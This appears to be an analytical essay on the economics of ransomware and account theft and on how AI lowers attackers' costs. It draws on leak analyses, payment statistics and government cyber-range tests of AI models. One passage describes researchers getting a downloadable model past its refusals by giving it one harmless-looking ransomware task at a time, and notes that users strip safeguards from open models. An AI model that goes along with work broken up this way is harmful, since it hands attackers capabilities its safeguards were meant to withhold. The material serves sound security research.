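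Most money mules can be used for only one transfer, and each has to be recruited. One study found that a botnet, a network of infected computers under a criminal's control, was collecting bank passwords at a rate of about 300,000 a year. Using them all would have taken roughly as many mules. The network equipment maker Cisco said in 2010 that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every one that the available mules could handle.

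Prices in criminal markets suggest the same shortage. One group of sellers offered logins with a face value of $10 million for $500, a price that makes little sense if a buyer can easily get the money out. Florêncio and Herley warn that these are only asking prices, and that nobody had published a report of an actual sale. Even so, the prices are evidence that the sellers had no good way to use the logins themselves.

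Other things that consumers have online were worth even less. Criminals could buy control of a thousand infected computers for $100 to $180, and the botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Attackers spent hours taking over the journalist Mat Honan's accounts and wiped several of his devices. Honan thought he was lucky that they had not gone on to his bank account, but Herley thinks he was almost certainly wrong, because they would have had great difficulty making any money from it.

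Florêncio and Herley limit their argument to the bank accounts of American consumers. Thieves did better with businesses, although banks recovered much of the money. One company lost $2 million and got back $1.8 million, and another lost $217,000 and got back $147,000. The shortage of mules also matters only to thieves who have to take money out of someone else's account. In 2014, Herley mentioned ransomware in one sentence, as a possibility that worked best against people without good backups. Gangs have since used it to get around the shortage by making victims send the money themselves.

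### What cheaper attacks would change

Herley's explanation depends on each attempt costing the attacker something. If attempts were free, or if the prize were infinite, every user would meet the profit condition. The traditional rule would then apply again, and users could not safely neglect any defence.

He gives three reasons why the cost of an attack is never zero. First, if it were, criminals would attack everyone all the time and use up every profitable opportunity as soon as it appeared, and there would be far more spam than there is. Second, programs need equipment and preparation, and a program that finds dozens of victims today may not find dozens more tomorrow. Third, turning access into money takes work even when getting access does not. He considers cost the main limit on attackers' effort.

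These are good reasons to think that an attempt costs something, but that alone doesn't explain why most people are safe. They are safe because T is much larger than d, and T falls in proportion to the cost of an attempt. An attack can therefore become worth trying on everybody while it still costs something.

Several other parts of the explanation depend on human labour. Attackers are outnumbered because each one is a person with limited time. If software did the work of personalised phishing and long confidence tricks, those attacks would become scalable too. In the dog's-name example, most of the effort goes into finding out the names of a million dogs. An attacker who could fail thousands of times could also learn which signs to look for, which Herley's attacker can't do.

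Cheaper break-ins would help thieves much less with getting money out of accounts. Banks would still reverse fraudulent transfers, and thieves who already had more stolen passwords than their money mules could handle would have no use for more passwords. Cheaper break-ins would also attract more criminals. Florêncio and Herley describe password theft as a trade that anyone can enter, in which each thief's share shrinks as others arrive and as banks and browser makers improve their defences. If AI lowers the cost per attempt for every criminal at once, competition will probably also reduce what each gains from it.

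## How ransomware gangs pick victims and get paid

Ransomware gangs don't need money mules because victims pay them directly in cryptocurrency, which banks can't take back. *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as one of several changes that made ransomware a large business in the late 2010s. Gangs also moved from individuals to organisations, which can afford larger ransoms, and began running each attack by hand and tailoring it to the victim. Payments traced in *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022) suggest that the new model was far more lucrative. Groups that leased their ransomware to other criminals had earned $95.7 million, compared with $5.5 million for mass-market ransomware, which more groups ran.

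Outsiders know how these gangs work largely because of three leaks. In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Ukrainian researcher published the internal chats of Conti, then one of the largest gangs. In early 2025 someone leaked 197,000 messages from Black Basta, which included former Conti members, according to *Black Basta exposed* (2025). That May, a hacker published a database from the site that a third gang, LockBit, used to manage its attacks.

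### The work in an attack

A gang's core team usually writes the ransomware and runs both the payment site and the "leak site", where it names victims and posts their data. It leases all this to affiliates, who break into companies and take most of the ransom. The core team of one gang, Conti, most often kept 20%.

An affiliate first needs a way into a network. He can buy one from an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the access. Brokers search huge collections of stolen passwords for accounts on remote-access systems, according to Cloudflare's *Black Basta's blunder*. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) traced at least $14 million in cryptocurrency to brokers in 2025, against about $820 million in ransoms. Some of the brokers' customers were not ransomware gangs, and many gangs get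 in without a broker, but access is cheap compared with what it can earn. The average price of access had fallen steeply to $439 by early 2026.

Once inside, the intruder has to find the machines that matter and take control of them. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) describes how LockBit's affiliates collected passwords from infected machines, mapped the network, switched off antivirus software and deleted the copies that Windows keeps for recovering files. People do most of this by hand. Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, found intruders moving from machine to machine in 76% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026 (*Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, 2026).

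Intruders also copied data out in 76% of those cases. They locked files or disrupted systems in only 42%, down from 58% a quarter earlier, according to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) by Veeam, which owns Coveware. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) attributes the move away from encryption partly to the labour it takes. But sorting through stolen data also takes labour. Gangs often use automated scripts to take whole databases, and RUSI's commentary argues that they then lack the people, the knowledge and sometimes the English to find the valuable parts.

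Castaño and colleagues grouped the attackers' messages in 51 LockBit negotiation chats by meaning and found the same steps recurring: a demand, free unlocking of a few files to prove that the key works, haggling, threats to publish stolen data, and instructions for paying. Somebody still has to answer each victim, and LockBit warned victims that a reply could take hours because of time zones.

Laundering takes the least work, because a ransom of any size needs only a few transfers. LockBit's software moved 19% to 20% of a typical ransom to an address the core team seems to have controlled, and the rest towards the affiliate. In many cases the affiliate's money ended up pooled with other people's at one of two large cryptocurrency exchanges. But Bitcoin leaves a public record, and some LockBit affiliates offered about 20% off to victims who paid in Monero, which is harder to trace. The discount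 gives a rough idea of how much avoiding the record was worth to them.

The core team's main expense was wages. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) identified what bitcoin addresses in the Conti chats were used for and found $31.2 million in expenses, including at least $21.9 million in pay. One manager's monthly payroll was $146,294 for 81 people, or about $1,800 each. Sixteen of them took other companies' software apart to see how it worked, and four researched targets using public sources. Conti advertised on ordinary Russian job sites, and some recruits did not know what their employer did.

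Gray and colleagues also found $77.9 million in likely ransoms to Conti. A fifth of that is about $16 million, too little to cover the expenses, so the researchers probably missed many payments. Chainalysis had estimated Conti's income at $180 million for 2021 alone.

### Choosing a victim

A ransomware gang can pick a company to extort and then look for a way in, or it can choose victims from the networks it can already enter. The gang Akira mostly did the second. In the summer of 2025 it used one software flaw to attack record numbers of companies, whatever their size. Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) describes this approach as cheap for the attackers, with lower demands than usual but a higher share of victims paying. Chainalysis also found that gangs are highly opportunistic, attacking whatever exposed systems they find without consistently favouring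 one industry.

Members of Black Basta kept a spreadsheet of potential victims, as TechSpot reported, and looked companies up on ZoomInfo, a business directory that lists revenue and staff. eSentire's *Initial takeaways from the Black Basta chat leaks* counted 380 different ZoomInfo links in the gang's leaked messages. H-ISAC's *Inside Black Basta* (2025), a bulletin for health organisations, reports that Black Basta put high-revenue companies with known weaknesses first. The gang therefore considered both the gain and the chance of success, much as the attacker in the model does.

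KELA's *Black Basta Leak* (2025) found that at least 11% of the companies behind these links later appeared as confirmed victims. The rest may include companies the gang rejected or failed to break into, and companies that paid quietly. SecurityWeek reports that the gang also used the profiles to decide how much to demand.

Some companies were supposed to be off limits for other reasons. Conti had a rule against attacking health care, which one of its main developers defended in the chats, but the gang still attacked Ireland's health service. Two victims in the LockBit chats were Russian or spoke Russian. The gang's administrator offered each a free decryption key and blamed an infiltrator for the attack, though the victims complained that the key did not work.

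The Silent Ransom Group, at the opposite extreme from Akira, targets American law firms. Its members read partners' profiles on firm websites, phone them posing as IT support, and have sometimes walked into offices to copy files in person. Coveware expects the campaign to reach most of the Am Law 100, a ranking of the country's largest law firms. A firm gains little from being better defended than its peers when the gang can work through all hundred.

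Nobody seems to have measured how many victims gangs choose in advance and how many they find because their systems are exposed. Coveware's casework comes closest. In the second quarter of 2026, its median client had 750 employees, and 76% of cases involved organisations with 11 to 10,000 employees. Coveware considers size a weak predictor of whether a company will face extortion, but a better predictor of how it will be attacked. Large companies tend to face targeted attempts to steal or use an employee's identity, while smaller ones tend to be attacked through unpatched software and exposed remote access. Veeam warns that these cases are not a representative sample, and companies that hire a negotiator probably differ from those that don't.

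### Setting the ransom

Researchers have modelled ransom demands as a game between the gang and the victim, and *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) builds on several such models. A simple version needs three quantities. Let v be what the victim would lose by refusing, t the chance, in the victim's opinion, that the gang will keep its promise, and r the ransom. The victim pays if

t × v > r

and the gang, which does not know v, chooses the r that maximises

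r × (share of victims for whom t × v > r)

Suppose a gang has broken into 100 companies that trust it completely (t = 1). Refusing to pay would cost 20 of them $1 million each and the other 80 $100,000 each. If the gang demands just under $100,000 from each company, they all pay and it earns about $10 million. If it demands just under $1 million from each, 80 refuse and it earns about $20 million. A gang can therefore earn more when 20% of its victims pay than when all of them do.

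If it could tell the companies apart, it would charge each group its own price and earn about $28 million. LockBit's affiliates tried to do this. Using documents from the stolen files, they quoted victims' insurance policies to show that the insurer would cover the ransom, and in one case cited the balance on the victim's bank statements.

In the same example, one company's precautions can help another. Suppose 11 of the 20 vulnerable companies install good backups, which reduce their loss from refusing to pay to $100,000. The high demand now earns only $9 million, so the gang earns more by asking everyone for the lower amount, and the nine companies without backups save $900,000 each. This is the LoJack effect from car theft. The benefit disappears if the gang can read each victim's files and find the nine.

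Trust matters most when the gang only has stolen data. A victim who buys a decryption key can check that it works, but nobody can check that criminals have deleted their copies. When police took over LockBit's systems in 2024, they found data that the gang had promised paying victims it would delete. In Coveware's cases from the second quarter of 2026, 15% of victims who had only lost data paid, against 19% of all victims. Payment is much more common after encryption. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey commissioned by a security company, 48% of organisations whose files attackers had encrypted paid the ransom.

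### Victims and payments in 2025 and 2026

Ransomware gangs named 7,515 victims on leak sites in 2025, according to figures from the security company GuidePoint cited in FIR Risk's *Ransomware's Profit Problem (And Why That Makes It Worse)* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, GuidePoint counted 2,760 victims, a record and 75% more than a year earlier (Hinton, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, 2026). Two other companies also counted a record that quarter. Check Point found 2,830 victims (Pogorelec, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, 2026), and Comparitech found 2,627 (Coker, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*, 2026).

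The three counts agree, which is reassuring, but they all rely on what criminals post. Gangs often remove the names of victims who pay, and some have reposted old ones or copied names from rival gangs' sites.

Payments are easier to verify because the transactions are public. The total paid probably changed little from 2024 to 2025, but the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556. Chainalysis traced $820 million for 2025, 8% less than its current figure of $892 million for 2024. However, its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, and it expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million as it identifies more payments.

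Chainalysis estimates that 28% of victims paid in 2025. It had put the share at 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023 and 63.8% in 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Coveware's payment rate, by contrast, was already between 25% and 36% in 2024 and has fallen only gradually since. Part of the drop in Chainalysis's figure may come from a longer and less reliable list of claimed victims.

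The table shows Coveware's recent quarters. The amounts marked "about" are worked back from the percentage changes that it published.

| Quarter | Share who paid | Median payment | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 23% | about $140,000 | about $377,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 20% | $325,000 | $591,988 |
| Q1 2026 | 23% | about $300,000 | about $681,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 19% | $150,000 | $1,880,612 |
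| Q3 2026 | just over 20% | $400,000 | $1,025,278 |

Coveware's median payment is several times Chainalysis's, probably because small victims rarely hire a negotiator such as Coveware. The average payment fluctuates because a few very large payments dominate it. *Who Pays?*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions a $19 million payment by the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026.

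### More attacks for the same money

In 2025 gangs claimed 50% more victims but payments fell by 8%, so they earned about 39% less per claimed victim than in 2024. Chainalysis attributes the drop in payments to better responses to break-ins, pressure from regulators, and police action against gangs and their suppliers. Arete, which helps victims recover, told Chainalysis that better backups and software that spots intruders early had also reduced payments.

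The change has affected the gang Cl0p most. Since 2021 it has run campaigns that each use an unknown flaw in one widely used product to steal data from all the product's customers at once. In *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), Coveware estimates from its own cases how many of these customers paid.

| Product and year | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
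|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | About 20% | 20 to 30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% | 50 to 75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | None recorded |

Cl0p got between 13 and 30 times as many victims from MOVEit as from GoAnywhere a few months earlier, but only about two to four times as many payers. RUSI's commentary cites signs that the gang struggled to manage so many victims at once. The data Cl0p stole through Cleo was not very sensitive, which may explain why nobody paid. But in 2025 Cl0p stole sensitive business data through an Oracle product, and most victims could not work out what it had taken. Even so, Coveware saw some of the lowest engagement and payment of any Cl0p campaign.

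Attacks can keep rising because each one can still be profitable. If a fifth of victims pay, Coveware's average payment for the third quarter of 2026 works out to about $205,000 per extorted victim, and an affiliate who keeps 80% would expect some $160,000 of that. Coveware's clients are probably richer than most victims, and the figure leaves out failed break-ins. Still, the payment rate could fall a long way before an affiliate who paid a few hundred dollars for access would do better to stop.

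Some gangs may also attack more companies to make up for earning less from each, and new gangs keep appearing. GuidePoint counted 112 active groups in the third quarter of 2026, up from 76 a year before. Davison (2026) reports in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* that the ten largest accounted for less than half of the activity Check Point observed. A gang with a small share of the trade has little reason to keep its promises, because if breaking them persuades companies never to pay, other gangs bear nearly all the loss.

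Damage can stay high even when ransom payments fall. A 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries. Chainalysis cites an estimate that it cost £1.9 billion, about three times what all ransomware gangs combined received that year.

### Whether better-defended companies suffer less

Cowbell, an American cyber insurer, recorded 45% more ransomware attacks in 2025 than in 2024, but the average ransom payment fell by roughly 44% between 2022 and 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Cyber Ransom Attacks Up, but Payments Headed Down on Better Preparedness* (2026). Cowbell's director of claims said a key reason was better preparation by clients, including strong backups and response plans. The company also credited its own negotiating and claims handling. Insurers can see both a client's defences and its losses, but these figures do not compare clients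 with and without backups, so they cannot show how much each defence contributed.

In the Sophos survey, 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped the attack before the criminals encrypted data or extorted them, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. Sophos attributes the difference to the larger organisations' greater resources. But size is a poor measure of the quality of defences, and larger companies also face different attackers.

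Even a clean comparison would not show whether attackers had moved on to other victims. If companies with a certain defence made fewer insurance claims, that would show they ran a lower risk, but attackers might have tried them and failed, skipped them and attacked someone else, or made fewer attacks altogether. Sophos surveyed only organisations that attackers had already hit, so its results cannot include a company that a gang considered and passed over. To find out whether attackers went elsewhere, researchers would need to follow similar companies nearby, as Maheshri and Mastrobuoni did with unguarded bank branches.

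## Which attack costs AI has cut

People do most of the work in a ransomware attack, from choosing the company to negotiating the ransom, and AI can take over some of it. That could lower the attacker's cost per attempt, c, or raise his chance of success, p. Either change lowers the average cost of a successful break-in, c / p. At $10,000 per attempt and a 20% chance of success, a break-in costs $50,000 on average, and halving c or doubling p would cut that to $25,000. But if the attacker can still make only 50 attempts a year, halving c leaves him with ten break-ins, while doubling p gives him twenty. Claims about cheaper attacks often mix up these two changes.

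### Finding targets and writing to them

The evidence is thinnest for the first stages of an attack. Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, says criminals now use AI to profile targets, write phishing messages and try stolen passwords on many companies' systems. *Flashpoint* (Millares, 2026), an article in the trade publication Channel Insider, quotes the company's analysts as saying that AI reduces the time, expertise and money this work takes. They give no figure for the saving on any one task, and they add that AI does not guarantee success. Target research was already a small expense, since only four of the 81 people on Conti's payroll did it.

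Personalised messages matter more, since they work far better than ordinary phishing but took too much labour for Herley's targeted attacker to send to most people. The closest thing to a measured price for AI-written personal messages comes from *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), in which language models wrote ransom notes that greeted the victim by name and listed her sensitive files. A whole simulated attack, including the note, cost about $0.70. A phishing message is harder to personalise in one respect, because the attacker has to learn about someone whose files he has not yet seen.

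### Finding a way in

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, start from a simple account of what an attack method is worth to a criminal:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack

The last term hardly depends on how many people use a program, because an attacker has to learn how the program works regardless. Little-used software has therefore been fairly safe, even though few people check it for flaws. If finding a flaw costs $1,000, Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs at least several thousand users to make a profit.

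Carlini and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome add-ons, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It flagged 54 as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them with serious flaws. The scan cost $270, or about $14 per confirmed flaw and $90 per serious one. At $90 per serious flaw and the same profit per user, an attacker would need only a few hundred users to break even. But the $270 does not include the researchers' checking, and the model could not yet build and test working attacks. The researchers considered the method too expensive for criminals at 2025 prices.

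Later models can handle more complicated flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, had several of them examine a cloud computing system. One found, for less than £150 in computing, a five-step attack that would let an ordinary user reach other users' data. The institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

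Attackers can also buy access to a victim's systems, and the price of that access has become a popular measure of AI's effect. Flashpoint says that AI drove the average price down by 69%, from $1,427 to $439. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* gives the same two prices, for early 2023 and early 2026, and attributes them to another security company, Darkweb IQ. Flashpoint's report also uses Chainalysis data on ransom payments, according to SiliconANGLE, so the two reports probably share one measurement. A summary of Chainalysis's findings by SANS, a security training organisation, puts the average at about $671 in 2025. If that figure is right, roughly three-quarters of the fall came before the much stronger hacking models of 2026.

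Darkweb IQ lists AI-assisted tools as one of several causes of the fall in the average price of access. Brokers also compete more, automate more, and have huge supplies of passwords from infostealers, programs that copy saved logins from infected computers. Flashpoint counted 7.4 million infected machines in the first half of 2026. Darkweb IQ says the result is an oversupply of cheap access that is hard to use, while access that gives control of a whole company network still sells at a premium. So the average price can fall because brokers are selling more poor access, even if good access costs as much as before.

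The price of initial access can also rise. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) reports that the average asking price went from $2,726 to $113,275 in a year. Rapid7 had added two criminal forums to its sample, and one of them, DarkForums, had by far the highest prices. The average on the other was almost $6,400. Because the samples differ so much, neither company's average shows how AI has affected prices. The fall that Flashpoint reports would in any case save a buyer only $988, compared with the $160,000 or so that an affiliate might expect from extorting one of Coveware's clients.

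### Working inside a network

The clearest measurements cover what happens after an intruder gets into a network. The AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and records how far AI models get in them without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Nobody defends either range, and the model starts with access to the network.

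Zero Energy, which the institute first reported on in December 2026, is much harder. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, says Zero Energy took five months to build and follows many recommended security practices. The institute planted a way through earlier ranges, but not through this one.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
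| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The last three rows show the two kinds of change separately. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the chance of success on this network rose from zero to near certainty. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, it could hardly rise further, but the median cost of a solved run fell from $429 to $168 and the median time from 42.6 hours to 15.4. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

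These tests left out some obstacles a real intruder would face. The institute switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The institute still says the results support OpenAI's assessment that both Astra models have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

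The AI Security Institute also tracks skill by the length of task a model can complete. A typical result in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. They solved nearly all of the institute's longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, so the tasks are now too short to measure the models' limits. Experts timed only some of the tasks, and only six took eight hours or more.

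The comparison with hiring a person has changed within the year. In April, Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculated that a human expert would be cheaper and more reliable than Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. In December, the median AI cost for a harder network was $168. A person who took 20 hours would have to work for $8.40 an hour to match that, which is less than the roughly $11 an hour that Conti's employees earned, based on about $1,800 a month for full-time work.

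Criminal wages are so low that cheaper labour alone would not change the business much. But the affiliates who break in usually take around 80% of the ransom, which suggests that their skill is scarce. A gang that could replace them with software would keep far more of each ransom and would no longer have to wait for skilled people to become free.

### Locking files and sorting stolen data

Raz and colleagues at New York University built Ransomware 3.0 to test whether a language model could run the later part of an attack unaided. The program contains written instructions instead of ready-made malicious code, and once on a machine, it uses a language model to write the code it needs. The model surveys the computer, picks out sensitive files, selects whether to steal, lock or destroy them, and writes the ransom note.

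The researchers prepared 30 sets of 200 to 500 files, with ten sensitive files hidden in each. They placed the sets on a simulated personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. They used two models that OpenAI had released for anyone to download.

The models found 63% to 69% of the sensitive files on average, but fewer than half on the controller, where the important files held settings rather than personal data. They nearly always chose the attack the researchers considered right for the machine. Code for locking files ran successfully in 85% of attempts, although the smaller model followed the published encryption method correctly in only one of the eight runs it completed. An attacker could usually allow for its mistakes, but in rare cases those mistakes might have made the files unrecoverable.

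An average run used 23,000 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge for text. Raz and colleagues put the cost at about $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices, and say that smaller downloadable models could bring it close to zero. That excludes the hardware, which in their tests included two large graphics processors.

The $0.70 figure also covers only part of an attack. The program started on a machine the attacker already controlled, with an internet connection to the model. Raz and colleagues did not test breaking in, gaining higher privileges, spreading to other machines, evading security software, negotiating or collecting payment. Ordinary ransomware also locks files without human help, so the $0.70 replaces little labour in that step. The saving more likely comes from not needing programmers to write the ransomware. An affiliate could then do without the core team's software,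 but would still need somewhere to collect payments and publish stolen data.

AI can sort stolen data that gangs lacked the labour to sort themselves. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. An older search tool found just over 300 passwords, and nearly a third of what it flagged was wrong. A language model found more than 600, and fewer than 5% of its results were wrong. The model cost $60 to $100, at least 40 times as much as the older tool, which cost $1.50. If each password was worth more than $0.40, and weeding out false alarms was free, the attacker's gain G rose by more than the cost c, so the model was worth paying for.

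Other searches weren't practical before. From everything one employee had sent or received, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that he was having an affair with a colleague, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Running that model over the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. Another model went through 680 recorded phone calls, about 23 hours of audio, for up to $15 and found three that clearly incriminated the company. In Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin translations, the older tool missed nearly all the passwords it had found in English, while the language model's results varied by only 6%. Gangs that can't read their victims' documents would benefit most from this.

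Some searches were still not worth the cost. Using a model to search a million web images, at about a cent each or roughly $10,000 in total, turned up 12 with real financial information. But prices have been falling quickly. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 was at launch, at less than a hundredth of the price.

### Negotiating

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI saves ransomware gangs in negotiations. Chainalysis reports only that researchers saw gangs trying out AI negotiators in mid-2025. Unlike LockBit's affiliates, a chatbot could answer at any hour. It could also deal with many victims at once. But it might not persuade more of them to pay, or get larger sums from those who did, since victims refuse mainly because they have backups or don't trust the gang.

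### More attempts, or better ones

The measurements so far come from single stages and test networks. To estimate the effect on whole attacks, Murray and colleagues, in a project led by the research group SaferAI, used scores on two hacking benchmarks and distinguished three ways in which AI could help:

- **Volume**: more attackers, or more attempts by each.
- **Efficacy**: a higher chance that an attempt succeeds.
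- **Targets**: attacks on larger, richer or better-defended victims than the attacker could otherwise manage.

The researchers broke each attack scenario into steps using a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. They estimated that AI helps most with getting into a system, running malicious code on it and doing the final damage, though the size of the gain varied widely within each. Neither beginners nor skilled groups consistently gained more. The estimated risk would be much higher still than with the AI of late 2025 if AI could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks.

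The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, than about chances of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a guess about the number of criminals has no such limit. The range tests do not help resolve this disagreement because they measure a model's success and cost, not how many people would use it for crime or how often.

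### The costs that remain

Computing now costs little per attempt, but an attacker can choose to spend more on it. The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that each tenfold increase in computing added about the same amount of progress through an attack, and it found no plateau. An attacker can therefore raise the chance of success, p, by raising the cost per attempt, c, which is worthwhile against a rich company but not against a poor one.

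AI companies also block ransomware requests and may close the customer's account, so Raz and colleagues avoided commercial services. Even the larger of their two downloaded models often refused to open private files, and completed that step in only 10% to 40% of runs. The researchers got it to accept most of the other steps without special tricks, by giving it one harmless-looking task at a time.

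Refusals hold attackers back mainly until a comparable downloadable model appears, because users can remove its safeguards. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best commercial ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a downloadable model from China's Moonshot AI that matched Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges, although neither completed the hardest one. Flashpoint also reports that criminals are moving their AI tools to private machines, where AI companies cannot monitor them.

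Detection is harder to assess because no defenders have been responding to alarms in the ranges. Ransomware 3.0 left fewer traces than ordinary ransomware because it touched only a few chosen files. But a program's repeated connections to a language model over the internet can reveal it. Raz and colleagues suggest restricting such connections, monitoring access to sensitive files and planting decoy files among them.

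Police can still find the people and servers behind an attack. In May 2025 an international operation called Endgame seized servers and led to arrests over malware that some ransomware gangs used to get into networks. Governments have also sanctioned companies that rent servers to criminals, including one linked to LockBit. Chainalysis says such actions have raised attackers' costs but have not drastically reduced the number of attacks.

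Laundering took little labour before AI, so AI has little labour to save. The public record of payments also remains. Chainalysis found that the ten largest ransomware operations of 2025 had distinct laundering habits, which help investigators follow people who work for more than one gang.

The largest obstacle to collecting a ransom is still that victims can refuse to pay. So few paid in 2025 that some gangs became more aggressive and contacted victims' employees and customers, according to Arete, while others began analysing stolen data to make more specific threats. Both tactics take extra work for each victim, and AI could do much of it. But a company that can restore its systems from backups doesn't need a decryption key, even if AI makes it easier for the gang to demand payment.

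## What happens to the safer firm when attackers can reach everyone

In the earlier example, the careful firm among the 1,000 was safe because attacking it would have lost the attacker money, and because he had time for only 50 attempts a year, all of which he could use on easier firms. Now suppose an attempt costs him $100 instead of $10,000, and he has time for more than 1,000 a year. A success still earns $100,000. An attempt still works 20% of the time at 999 firms and 5% of the time at the careful one.

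The $100 is an assumption. It is the same order of magnitude as the $168 in computing that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to get through the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, but it excludes the cost of buying access and of everything that happens after the break-in.

The profit threshold, c / G, falls from 10% to 0.1%. An attack on the careful firm succeeds 5% of the time, which was below the old threshold but is far above the new one. Each attempt on the firm now earns the attacker $4,900 on average, so he attacks it along with the rest.

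| Cost per attempt | Capacity | Attempts a year | Break-ins a year | Ordinary firm's yearly risk | Careful firm's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 1% | 0% |
| $100 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 1% | 0% |
| $10,000 | Over 1,000 | 999 | About 200 | 20% | 0% |
| $100 | Over 1,000 | 1,000 | About 200 | 20% | 5% |

The careful firm is at risk only if attempts get cheaper and the attacker's capacity also rises. If attempts only get cheaper, he still has 999 easier firms to take up his whole year. Extra capacity alone puts ordinary firms at risk, but he would still lose money attacking the careful one.

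Murray and colleagues call a rise like this one, from 50 attempts a year to 1,000, volume uplift. Attacks also generally increase in their scenarios, partly because AI brings in people who would not have tried before.

The careful firm's risk of a break-in used to be zero and is now 5% a year, a quarter of its peers' 20%. That is five times the 1% risk an ordinary firm used to face, and it assumes only one attempt a year, though attackers have time for more. Even so, the careful firm's defences are worth more to it than before. If a break-in costs $1 million, they used to save it $10,000 a year on average by removing a 1% risk. Now they save it $150,000 a year by cutting a 20% risk to 5%.

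### What a successful break-in costs the attacker

An attacker needs 1 / p attempts on average for one success, so he makes a profit only if G is larger than c / p, the average cost of a successful break-in. A firm's own defences therefore protect it, whatever other firms do, when

c / p > G

Breaking into the careful firm used to cost $200,000 and bring in $100,000. Now that an attempt costs $100, breaking in costs $2,000. To push that back up to $200,000, the firm would have to cut the attacker's chance of success to 0.05%, or one attempt in 2,000. If attempts become 100 times cheaper, the firm has to make success 100 times less likely to stay as well protected.

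Even if only 0.05% of attempts succeeded, some firms would still be worth attacking. If a success were worth $10 million to the attacker, because the company is very large or because the attacker wants something other than money, an attempt costing $100 would be worth $5,000 on average.

Small firms lose a different protection, which is that they weren't worth attacking. Breaking into an ordinary firm used to cost $50,000 on average, so attacking one that would yield $10,000 made no profit. Now it costs $500. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) makes this point about the Mittelstand, Germany's small and mid-sized companies, which used to look too small to justify a tailored attack. In a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 57% of small and mid-sized businesses said a cybersecurity problem could well put them out of business.

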